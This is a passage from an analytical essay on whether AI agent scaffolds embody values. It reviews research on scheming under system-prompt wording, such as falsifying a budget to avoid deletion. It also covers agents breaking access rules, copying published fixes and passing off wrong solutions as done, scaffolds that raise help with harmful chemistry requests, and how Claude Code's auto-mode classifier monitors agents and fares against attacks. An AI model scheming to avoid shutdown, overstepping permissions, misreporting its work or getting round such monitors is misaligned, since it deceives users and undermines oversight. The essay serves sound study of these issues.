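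*AI Wellbeing* connects this architecture with dispositions more directly. Some philosophers think that believing something means having suitable dispositions to speak, act and reason. On that theory, the paper argues, a sentence in the agent's memory can amount to a belief, partly because the architecture gives the agent those dispositions. This best fits the view that the dispositions belong to the model and scaffold together, since the sentence would do nothing without a model to interpret it. But the scaffold still determines which sentences the model receives and in what role.

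One reply is that an agent may not pursue a stored goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents explicit goals and studied how far they drifted from those goals over time. They warn that the drift can be gradual and hard to notice. A model may also have tendencies from its training that appear nowhere in the files.

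Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered a version of this worry, in which a future model secretly promotes goals of its own. They answered that the model has no reason to mislead anyone, because nobody tells it that its outputs control an agent. That was reasonable for Smallville, but prompts in current scaffolds routinely identify the model as an agent and describe its tools. Their other answer holds up better. If a model's weights stay fixed while the agent runs, it would have to store a long-term plan in the agent's memory, where people could find it. But people would have to recognise the plan, and a model might arrive at the same bad plan afresh on each call without storing anything.

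The architecture argument gives good reason to think that a scaffold contributes to an agent's character, but less reason to think that we can predict what the agent will do from its files alone.

### From a disposition to a value

Even if experiments showed that scaffold B makes a wide range of models delete more mail, it wouldn't follow that the scaffold embodies a value, because a disposition can exist without any valuing of what it leads to. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man, now known as Radioman, who is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across but sees nothing good in doing so.

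The philosopher Patrick Butlin used this example in 2024 to dispute Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim that language agents have desires. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides from the Sorbonne, Butlin accepts that such agents represent goals but thinks a goal is a desire only if the agent uses it in genuine practical reasoning and acquired it through a process that tends to make the agent's desires fit together. The Smallville characters fail the second condition because their designers fixed their goals.

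A scaffold could embody a value without desiring anything, however, just as a sea dike can embody safety. To get from its disposition to a value, a critic of neutrality could argue as follows:

1. Scaffold B tends to make a wide range of models delete mail without approval.
2. Its makers designed it to do so, or kept the design because it did so, in order to put speed ahead of user control.
3. An artifact embodies a ranking of values if its makers gave or kept a tendency in order to serve that ranking, and the tendency does serve it.
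4. So scaffold B embodies a preference for speed over user control.

The two-by-two test bears only on the first premise. Evidence for the second would have to come from design notes, test results and the people who made the decisions. The third is a philosophical principle close to the one van de Poel and Kroes defend. Pitt would reject it. Klenk would replace the second and third premises with the claim that people have reason to oppose what the scaffold enables.

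Suppose scaffold B has a bug that cuts off the end of long prompts, where the operator has put a warning about deletion. Every model in the experiment deletes more mail as a result, but the makers don't know about the bug, so the second premise is false. They then discover it, notice that the agent finishes more tasks with it, and leave it in because they care more about speed than about the user's control. The second premise is now true, although the scaffold's code and the rates in the table haven't changed.

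## What happens when the model stays the same and the scaffold changes

Researchers have run several versions of the two-by-two test, usually with more models and scaffolds. They measured different behaviors, such as whether agents gave biased answers, helped with harmful requests, repaired software or opened records they had no permission to see. Some studies found that changing the scaffold had almost no effect, while others found a very large one.

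### Four safety tests, with and without a scaffold

The largest comparison is Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which gave six models the same questions in four configurations. In the direct configuration, the model received only the question. In ReAct, it could use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search before answering. In the multi-agent scaffold, the model criticised its first answer in a second call and could then revise it. In map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, answered them in separate calls, and combined the results in a last call.

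The questions came from four benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. Gringras combined XSTest and OR-Bench into a third, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The fourth tests for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed. Gringras collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112. Most of the discarded answers came from the wrong version of Google's Gemini.

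Across all the benchmarks, the models gave safe answers an average of 75.9% of the time directly, 75.1% in ReAct, 75.0% in the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% in map-reduce. On TruthfulQA, however, "safe" only means correct.

Gringras used an equivalence test to show that ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold made no practical difference to the score. The lack of a statistically significant effect would not have been enough, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real effect. In an equivalence test, the researcher decides in advance how large a difference would matter, and Gringras chose two percentage points in either direction. Two configurations count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies inside that margin. The interval ran from −1.19 to −0.30 points for ReAct and from −1.37 to −0.28 for the multi-agent scaffold, so both passed. Neither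 interval includes zero, so each scaffold probably did lower the score, but by less than the margin.

Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. Gringras also expresses this as a "number needed to harm", a measure from medicine, which is one divided by the increase in the rate of bad outcomes:

1 ÷ 0.073 ≈ 14

For every 14 questions that went through map-reduce, the models gave about one more unsafe answer than they would have given directly, a difference of 7.3 points. This rate depends on the mix of questions. It was one more unsafe answer for every 5 questions on TruthfulQA and every 12 on BBQ, while map-reduce improved the score on XSTest and OR-Bench.

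The averages make the other two scaffolds look more neutral than they were. The multi-agent scaffold raised the TruthfulQA score by about four points and lowered the BBQ score by more than seven, and these changes largely cancelled out in the average. ReAct lowered the score on XSTest and OR-Bench by about five points. When Gringras ran the equivalence test separately for each scaffold and benchmark, only four of the twelve comparisons passed.

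ReAct's small average effect is also less surprising given that the models used a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs for which Gringras had records. In most of the others, the scaffold called the model once, much as in the direct configuration. Gringras built all three scaffolds for the experiment and kept them simple, so the results may not apply to products such as Claude Code. Gringras also wrote much of the testing software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. When that model is excluded from the analysis, the effect of map-reduce falls to 5.6 points, and the effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant.

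### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. When a model in the map-reduce scaffold split a question into sub-questions, it usually left out the answer options. Gringras traced 150 questions, half of which had options, and found signs of the options in only 8 of the 423 prompts sent to the workers, the calls that answer the sub-questions. The final call received the full question, but it had to choose an option using answers that the workers had produced, usually without the options.

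Gringras then tried a version of map-reduce that gave every worker the options and told it to consider them. On 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 in ordinary map-reduce and 186 with the options restored, so it recovered 29 of the 32 it had lost. GPT-5.2 recovered 40% of its loss, and DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2 recovered more than 60%. Llama 4 Maverick, which had lost 15 safe answers, recovered none.

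Answer format can change scores even when no scaffold drops the options. Gringras put 220 questions to five models in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. On sycophancy, the models resisted the user's opinion 33.7% of the time when they had options and 53.3% when they wrote their own answers. On BBQ, the safe rate was 94.3% in multiple-choice form and 99.2% in open-ended form. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the multiple-choice score was 9.2 points higher. These gaps are hard to interpret because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and another language model judged the open-ended ones, so some of the difference may come from the marking.

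In an earlier post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras concluded that the scaffold finding "was actually a format finding". The October 2026 version of the paper is rightly more cautious. Every worker in the format experiment saw the whole question, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a scaffold removes part of it. Restoring the options also changed the workers' instructions, and that change alone may have helped.

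Because the options were lost, it would be wrong to say that map-reduce made the models 7.3 points more biased or dishonest. But the scaffold still caused the loss, and losing part of a request could matter outside a test. Suppose an employee asks her email assistant to answer her suppliers but leave the replies as drafts. If the scaffold has the model split this into sub-tasks, a worker might receive "answer the supplier" without the instruction to leave the reply as a draft.

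### The same scaffold, opposite effects

On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but the models behaved very differently from one another. This table gives Gringras's figures for how often each model resisted the user's opinion. Gemini is missing because of the mix-up over versions.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
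| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

The interaction effect between Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 is 35.6 points, close to the 40 points in the invented example. Someone who tested map-reduce only on Llama 4 would have recommended it as a way to reduce sycophancy, which would have been badly wrong for Opus.

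Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions in half of its sets of sub-questions, and Llama 4 in about a quarter. Opus resisted the user's opinion 18.7% of the time when it mentioned these things and 46.0% of the time when it didn't. Llama 4 showed a similar gap. This suggests how the interaction could arise, because in map-reduce each model writes some of its own prompts, and different models will write different ones. But this is only a correlation, and Opus may have mentioned these things more on questions where it was already more likely to agree with the user.

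In the table, the five models ranged from 11.0% to 49.0% in the direct configuration, but four of them were between 29.8% and 33.4% in map-reduce. So map-reduce may have made the models more alike instead of moving them all in one direction. That would also be a tendency of the scaffold, but five models are too few to establish it, and GPT-5.2 doesn't fit the pattern.

### Harmful requests to chemistry agents

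Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, found much larger effects. They ran four of OpenAI's models in each of five scaffolds designed for scientific work, and also without a scaffold. They sent each model and agent 50 requests for help in making chemicals more harmful, repeating each request three times, and counted a request as successful if at least one of the three responses gave real help.

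When Lee and colleagues made the requests openly, GPT-5.2 helped with 2% of them without a scaffold and 72% in the DrugAgent scaffold. This table shows the change in percentage points for open requests.

| Scaffold | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
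| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

Each of the 50 requests is worth two points, so the small changes mean little. The increases for DrugAgent with the first three models are far too large to dismiss, but even DrugAgent made no difference with GPT-6-Luna.

Lee and colleagues also tried disguising the requests, which produced both increases and decreases. In another test, they used an automated attack that adapted to the agent's replies. It succeeded on 2% of requests with GPT-5.5 alone and on 38% to 60% with the model in a scaffold. STELLA, which had looked harmless when the requests were open, raised the attack's success rate by 52 points with GPT-5.5 and by 28 with GPT-6-Luna. An operator who had tested STELLA only with open requests would have missed this. CACTUS, however, lowered the attack's success rate with GPT-5.2 by 20 points, from 56% for the model alone.

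ChemToolAgent and Biomni slightly improved GPT-5.2's score on a set of difficult science questions, so these two scaffolds didn't simply make the model worse at everything, including refusing. Lee and colleagues say they don't know which parts of the scaffolds were responsible for the drop in refusals. It could have been the instructions, the added context, the tools or the repeated calls to the model. They ran the adaptive attack only once, used GPT-5.5 to judge the responses, and did not have chemists check whether the advice would work. The 72% figure therefore shows how often GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent tried to help, but not whether it could have helped someone do harm.

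### Coding ability and cost

Researchers studying software agents have mostly measured how many tasks an agent completes and how many tokens (roughly, word fragments) it processes. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two, but that eight-point gap is only four tasks. The difference in token use was much larger. With both models, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose for each task solved.

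That ratio may be too high. By Vats and Golev's figures, an average attempt with Qwen in Goose used about 13,500 tokens over 18 turns, or about 750 a turn. Even a very sparse scaffold resends about 800 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with each call, not counting the conversation. Unless Goose works differently, its count probably leaves out much of the text it sends repeatedly. Vats and Golev note that the scaffolds report tokens differently, but they think the ratio holds because Goose does report a total.

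Vats and Golev also argue that each scaffold has its own way of failing, whichever model is in it. Their best evidence is from OpenHands, where the agent submitted wrong solutions as finished work six times with Qwen and eight times with MiniMax, which never happened in Goose or OpenCode. The contrast between Goose and OpenCode is weaker. They describe Goose as stopping when it is stuck and OpenCode as running out of time, but they attribute more failures to faulty reasoning than to any other cause in both scaffolds, with both models.

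*Same Model, Different Harness*, the August 2026 paper that recommends testing model and scaffold as one unit, found a large difference in ability between two configurations of a single scaffold. In the ordinary one, the whole conversation stays in the model's context window, and the run ends when the window is full. In the other, the scaffold shortens old tool results as space runs out, prompts the model to try something else when it keeps repeating a failed command, and fixes a few predictable problems with commands. With a window of 20,480 tokens, a Qwen model solved 43 of 169 tasks in the ordinary configuration and 72 in the other. Three other models also improved under the same rules. With a window about 13 times as large, the difference for the Qwen model nearly disappeared. The experiment can't show which change helped most, because the second configuration always included all of them.

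*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) includes a control that the other coding comparisons lack. Because results vary from run to run, Liu and Han also reran each model in the same scaffold. They tested seven models in three scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent. On 45 difficult tasks, rerunning typically changed the result for 13% of tasks, switching scaffolds also for 13%, and switching models for 26%. The files that agents edited were also about as similar after a change of scaffold as after a rerun.

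Reruns can also expose a false finding. On a larger set of 445 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did almost equally well in all three scaffolds on the first run. On the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. Vats and Golev ran each combination once, so their eight-point gap could have arisen in the same way.

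Liu and Han did find some real effects, but these depended on the model. OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, but 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the difficult tasks. A limit on the length of a single response probably explains the Qwen result. When Qwen reached the limit in Claude Code, the scaffold prompted it to continue. OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successful attempts from 86 to 99 out of 146, though chance could still explain an improvement of that size.

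The scaffold's effect on cost also depended on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, OpenCode, which had been the expensive one in Vats and Golev's study. With Claude Opus 5.5, all three cost nearly the same. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every call, while mini-SWE-agent sends only 800. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash used more tokens in mini-SWE-agent because it took many more steps there.

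### Breaking rules on the way to a correct answer

A test score doesn't show how the agent got its result. Liu and Han let the agents use the web in early runs. In 71% of the attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published fix for the problem. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested for this systematically in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*. They wrote 210 tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and office work, each with rules about which tools and records an agent could use and what it could pass on to other agents. The test software recorded every tool call and message in a log that the agents couldn't see or alter. Liu and colleagues then scored each combination of model and scaffold from 0 to 1 on how well it followed the rules.

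Agents often finished tasks while breaking rules. One of them was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, the assistant that deleted Summer Yue's emails. When it completed at least 80% of a task, it scored only 0.35 for following the rules. Agents generally chose sensible tools but used them on the wrong records or off-limits ones.

Three pairs of results allow a comparison between scaffolds with the same model:

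| Model | Change of scaffold | Task completion | Keeping to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenClaw to Claude Code | 0.74 to 0.82 | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw to Claude Code | 0.64 to 0.68 | 0.38 to 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw to Codex | 0.66 to 0.76 | 0.53 to 0.34 |

The agents completed more of their tasks in all three cases, but the Claude models broke fewer rules in Claude Code, while GPT-5.4 broke more in Codex. Liu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5.4 taking many more actions in Codex, which gave it more chances to break a rule. They didn't run Claude in Codex or GPT-5.4 in Claude Code, so the results don't show whether Codex would make other models break more rules. The choice of model mattered even more than the scaffold. In OpenClaw alone, scores for following rules ranged from 0.34 for Opus 4.6 to 0.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

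If conduct varies this much between scaffolds, asking a model how it would behave may not reveal much about how an agent built on it would behave. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) make this argument in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, which criticizes tests that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. They imagine a question that describes a dilemma in a few sentences and gives the model two options for whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced. An agent in that situation would have to notice one relevant email among others about lunch plans, office gossip and a fire safety policy. It could take many actions, see the results and adjust its plan, and its scaffold would give it memory and prompt it to plan. Each of these differences could change what it does.

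Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out as agents, and Lee and colleagues' results for DrugAgent are consistent with this. They also argue, less convincingly, that there would be little reason to build scaffolds if people could work out what a scaffold does from a model's answers. People build scaffolds because a model can't run a command by itself, and they would still need scaffolds if the model's answers predicted its conduct perfectly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their evidence is preliminary and that the question is open. A model's answers might still help predict which of two models will make the safer agent, even if they are a poor guide to how often either will misbehave.

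### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. Liu and Han counted repaired programs and found that changing the scaffold usually mattered no more than trying again. Liu and colleagues counted both broken rules and finished work, and found more of each when GPT-5.4 ran in Codex instead of OpenClaw. Both findings can be true of the same scaffold. Gringras's benchmarks are questionnaires, so the models were only answering questions, even in ReAct. We can therefore infer little from the small effect in ReAct about what an agent with access to someone's mailbox would do.

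The safety studies are even harder to compare because they used different answer formats. Gringras mostly used multiple-choice questions, where a scaffold that drops the answer options will produce more answers that count as unsafe. Lee and colleagues used open-ended requests, where this error can't occur. The seven-point fall in one study and the 70-point rise in the other therefore measure different things and can't be placed on the same scale.

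All these researchers also changed several things at once, because switching scaffolds changes the instructions, tools, memory and stopping rule. Some of these changes may work against each other. For instance, the critic in Gringras's multi-agent scaffold was told to look for both bias and factual errors, which may be why TruthfulQA scores went up while BBQ scores went down. The drop in BBQ scores often came from models choosing "unknown" when the text did contain the answer.

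A scaffold's measured effect also depends on the test conditions. The rules for shortening old tool results helped a great deal when the context window was small and very little when it was large. OpenCode's handling of long responses matters only with a model that writes them. The same scaffold may therefore show no effect under easy conditions and a large effect near one of its limits.

### Strict neutrality and fixed dispositions

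These experiments refute the claim that changing the scaffold never changes what an agent does. The effect goes beyond the trivial fact that a model can't delete emails without a delete tool. Without a scaffold, GPT-5.2 could have written out harmful advice but nearly always declined to. In DrugAgent it usually tried to help, although chemistry tools may have made some of the answers easier to produce.

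A neutralist can fairly reply that many scaffolds are close to neutral for some purposes. Liu and Han compared pairs of scaffolds with four models on the larger set of tasks, and in eight of the twelve comparisons they could rule out a difference of more than five points. A firm that cares only about how many bugs Claude Code or mini-SWE-agent will fix can probably choose between them on price. It can't assume that the two are equally safe, because Liu and Han didn't test safety.

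Map-reduce made Opus 4.6 more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so, and OpenCode helped one model and hurt another, so scaffolds don't generally have fixed dispositions that affect every model in the same way. In such cases, it makes more sense to attribute the change to the model and scaffold together.

Some tendencies did carry over from one model to another. The rules in *Same Model, Different Harness* helped all four models when space was short, which is in tension with the paper's view that model and scaffold should count as a single solver. If the benefit depended on particular pairings of model and scaffold, there would be no reason to expect it with the next model. OpenHands also led both models in Vats and Golev's study to submit wrong solutions.

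OpenCode shows that a scaffold can behave the same way with every model and still produce different results. It never continues a response that has reached the length limit. OpenCode doesn't make DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash worse at coding, but an operator who knows how much a new model writes could predict whether this behavior will cause trouble.

Nobody has yet identified a rule like this for DrugAgent, which made three of OpenAI's models much more willing to help with openly harmful requests but had no such effect on a fourth. Lee and colleagues didn't test models from any other company.

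## How default tools and permission settings shape what agents and users do

Lee and colleagues couldn't tell which part of DrugAgent made OpenAI's models so willing to help, because whole scaffolds differ in many ways at once. To learn what one tool or one line of a prompt does, an experimenter has to change only that. Hopman, Elstner and colleagues did this in *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, a March 2026 study of scheming, in which an agent secretly acts against its user's wishes, for instance to avoid deletion.

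### One missing tool

Hopman and colleagues built four realistic tasks in which an agent could protect itself, gain resources or preserve its goals by deceiving its user. In one, the agent analyses a budget in a spreadsheet and finds that deleting the agent itself is the cheapest option. It can report this or falsify the figures. The team ran most versions of each task 100 times.

Without any special prompting, the only agent that schemed was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which falsified the budget in three runs. The agents hardly ever mentioned that they might be in a test, so suspicion probably doesn't explain the low rate of scheming, although a model could suspect a test without mentioning it.

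The researchers then added passages to the system prompt that encouraged the agent to act independently and pursue its goal. Passages from earlier safety tests, written to provoke bad behavior, raised Gemini's rate on the budget task from 3% to 91%. Passages from real products, including Cursor, Codex and the Comet browser, mostly left the rates near zero. This supports the neutralist, since makers write such passages to keep agents working, and the passages rarely led to deception. But one passage from Comet raised Gemini's rate to 59%, and the model cited its wording to justify the deception.

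It is hard to measure what lowers a rate that is already near zero, so Hopman and colleagues used Gemini with the Comet passage as a test case and changed other parts of the set-up.

| Change to the set-up | Runs with scheming |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Remove the file-editing tool | 7% |
| Remove all tools | 63% |
| Remove the threat of deletion | 3% |
| Make the agent's analysis one input among many | 7% |

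The accompanying paper's abstract gives 3% instead of 7% when the editing tool is missing. With 100 runs, chance could easily produce a difference of that size, and the drop is very large with either figure.

*SchemeArena* (2026), another set of tests, separates the propensity to scheme from the capability to carry it out, and removing a tool could affect either. An agent can't falsify a spreadsheet it can't edit, but lost capability can't be the whole explanation here, because the rate was 63% when the agent had no tools at all. An agent with no tools could presumably still mislead the user in its written summary. An agent that had lost only the editing tool could have done the same but seldom did.

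Another result suggests that the tool may have worked partly as a hint. Telling the agent "I'll read the spreadsheet later" should have deterred it from scheming, but in some versions of the task it raised the rate of scheming by up to 25 points. The agent's reasoning showed that the remark drew its attention to the chance to edit the spreadsheet first. The definition of an editing tool is also text that the model receives on every call, so it might have a similar effect. This doesn't explain why the rate was so high without any tools, and I don't know of a good explanation.

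The experiment shows that a single tool can change what an agent does with abilities it still has, but not that editing tools dispose agents to deceive. Gemini Flash and Grok 4 schemed less when they had tools, so the effect again depends on the model, and the researchers chose the test case because its scheming rate was high. Still, a safety test of one configuration may not apply to the same scaffold with one tool removed.

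### Why people keep defaults

Permission settings affect users as well as models, and many users never choose one. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results from 73,675 people, comparing opt-out defaults, like automatic enrolment in British pensions, with opt-in ones.

The researchers measured each effect as the difference between the opt-out and opt-in groups divided by the standard deviation. The average effect was 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points. If 40% of people would opt in to something, about 67% would stay in it by default.

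The effect varied a great deal. It was positive and statistically significant in 46 of the 58 sets of results, unclear in ten, and reversed in two. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation, or as something they already had and would have to give up. Both seem likely with agents. A first-time user of a coding agent may reasonably assume that the company chose a sensible setting, since it knows the product better than she does.

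Jachimowicz and colleagues finished their search in 2017, so none of these studies involved today's agents. Permission settings also differ from pensions. A worker who stays in a pension plan has nothing more to do, but a user who keeps approval prompts may have to answer another one in a minute, and each prompt gives her a reason to change the setting. An agent that never asks gives her no such reminder, so I expect people to abandon a default of asking more often than a default of not asking.

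### Users who turned approvals off

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that new users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

A neutralist could cite these figures as support, since the scaffold came with one setting and people who wanted another chose it. They also kept paying attention. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of its turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

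But the figures can't show that the default had no effect, because we don't know what the same people would have done with a different default. If the default made no difference, about 80% of new users' sessions would still include approvals even if people had to turn them on, and research on defaults gives good reason to doubt that. The rise with experience is also hard to interpret, because people who couldn't tolerate the prompts may have stopped using Claude Code before their 750th session. Anthropic notes that some of the rise may come from users adjusting the product to preferences they already had.

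The prompts also led many users to bypass them, which their makers can't have wanted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Many users had also written rules that let the agent run any Python program without asking, which is nearly the same as letting it run anything.

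OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a sizable minority allowed every command that began with "python". One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals.

Repeated prompts under the default of asking for permission seem to have pushed some people into settings with less protection than a milder default would have given them. This is a stronger objection to neutrality than the default effect alone, because it concerns how a default affects even the people who switch away from it.

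### Claude Code stops asking

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option on 24 March 2026. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) still described asking before every file change and command as "a safe default". On 7 August, the company announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August.

People who had chosen another setting might be asked once whether to switch, and settings fixed by an administrator did not change. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through the API or a cloud provider kept the old default for a while. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) notes that by late September a new version had made auto mode the general default. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, this default applies to interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced the same change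 for most Claude apps on the three original plans. That matters to people who have never written a program, since auto mode also removes the approval step for emails that Claude sends.

In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without review, with a few exceptions. Most other actions, including many shell commands, go to the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from March, explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

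Anthropic's first reason for the change was that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they were capable of saying no. The company concluded that many people were approving prompts without reading them. The approval rate alone doesn't establish this, because careful reviewers would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly all the requested actions were safe, and Anthropic accepts that most of them probably were.

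**The experiment.** A better test is whether people notice a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because the command never ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

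| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is the strongest evidence for the change, because the people and the classifier judged the same commands and the gap between them is very large. But it probably exaggerates how careless developers are. The testers were working in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs, and had nothing to lose if the agent destroyed it. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. An evaluation in March did measure them, and the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff. In the same evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real cases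 in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session for how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

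These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm. For example, if the safety system flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and six of those involved serious harm, the share would be 6%. If it flagged 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions and seven of those involved serious harm, the share would be 2.3%, even though auto mode had one more harmful session. These numbers are invented, and the real ones may well favor auto mode, but Anthropic's two percentages aren't enough to tell. People also chose their own mode, and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

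**Tests by outside firms.** Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. Anthropic then strengthened it, and its miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hostile instructions hidden in web pages and other content could hijack an agent. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, compared with 5.83% against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with OpenAI's automatic reviewer.

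How much automatic review helped in this test depended heavily on which model it was protecting. Anthropic reports that only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against its latest models with permission checks turned off, so nearly all of the protection came from the models rather than from auto mode. Turning on automatic review made a much larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the share of attacks that succeeded from 19.03% to 5.83%.

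Anthropic had a clear interest in these results. It sells access to Claude, and it says auto mode makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks running for hours. It also reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review, though teams that were already producing more may have adopted it sooner. The company chose what to measure, commissioned the outside work and published the results to explain a decision it had already made. But it disclosed enough for readers to find several of the weaknesses described here.

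The March account is also more cautious than the August announcement. It calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and says the mode is mainly for those who would otherwise skip the checks. By August, Anthropic was comparing auto mode with an average user who clicks through prompts. Auto mode can check actions better than that user but worse than a careful one, and making it the default applies it to both. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

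Outside reaction was fairly mild. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, took the change as a sign of great confidence and recalled Anthropic staff telling him that almost everyone at the company used the mode. Vonk (2026), a consultant who likes auto mode, objected to the new default in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*. He had switched to the mode in June and accepted responsibility for any bad result, but he thought the default was different because it also covers "everyone who never thought about it".

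### Three sets of defaults

Other scaffold makers have chosen different defaults. This table compares the defaults for interactive work in Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. It relies on Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as it stood in June 2026, and OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*.

| Scaffold | What the agent can do without review | What needs review | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
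| Claude Code | Read files, and edit files in the project folder | Most other actions, including many shell commands | A classifier |
| Codex | Read files, and edit files and run commands in the project folder, without network access | Edits elsewhere and commands that need the network | The user |
| OpenClaw | Run any command on the computer that hosts it | Nothing, unless the operator tightens the settings | Nobody |

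The table simplifies all three. Codex recommends its standard setting only for folders under version control, where people can usually undo a bad edit, and recommends read-only access for other folders. Codex's web search tool normally uses OpenAI's stored index instead of live pages, which reduces the agent's exposure to hostile instructions. OpenClaw's defaults are stricter if the operator runs commands in a sandbox. An operator can also withhold the command tool, so the agent can't run commands even though the approval settings would allow all of them.

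OpenAI and Anthropic had similar evidence about approval prompts but chose different defaults. In April, Trębacz and colleagues called automatic review "a safer default" and made much the same argument for it, including the point about tired users. But in June, Codex still sent approval requests to the user by default.

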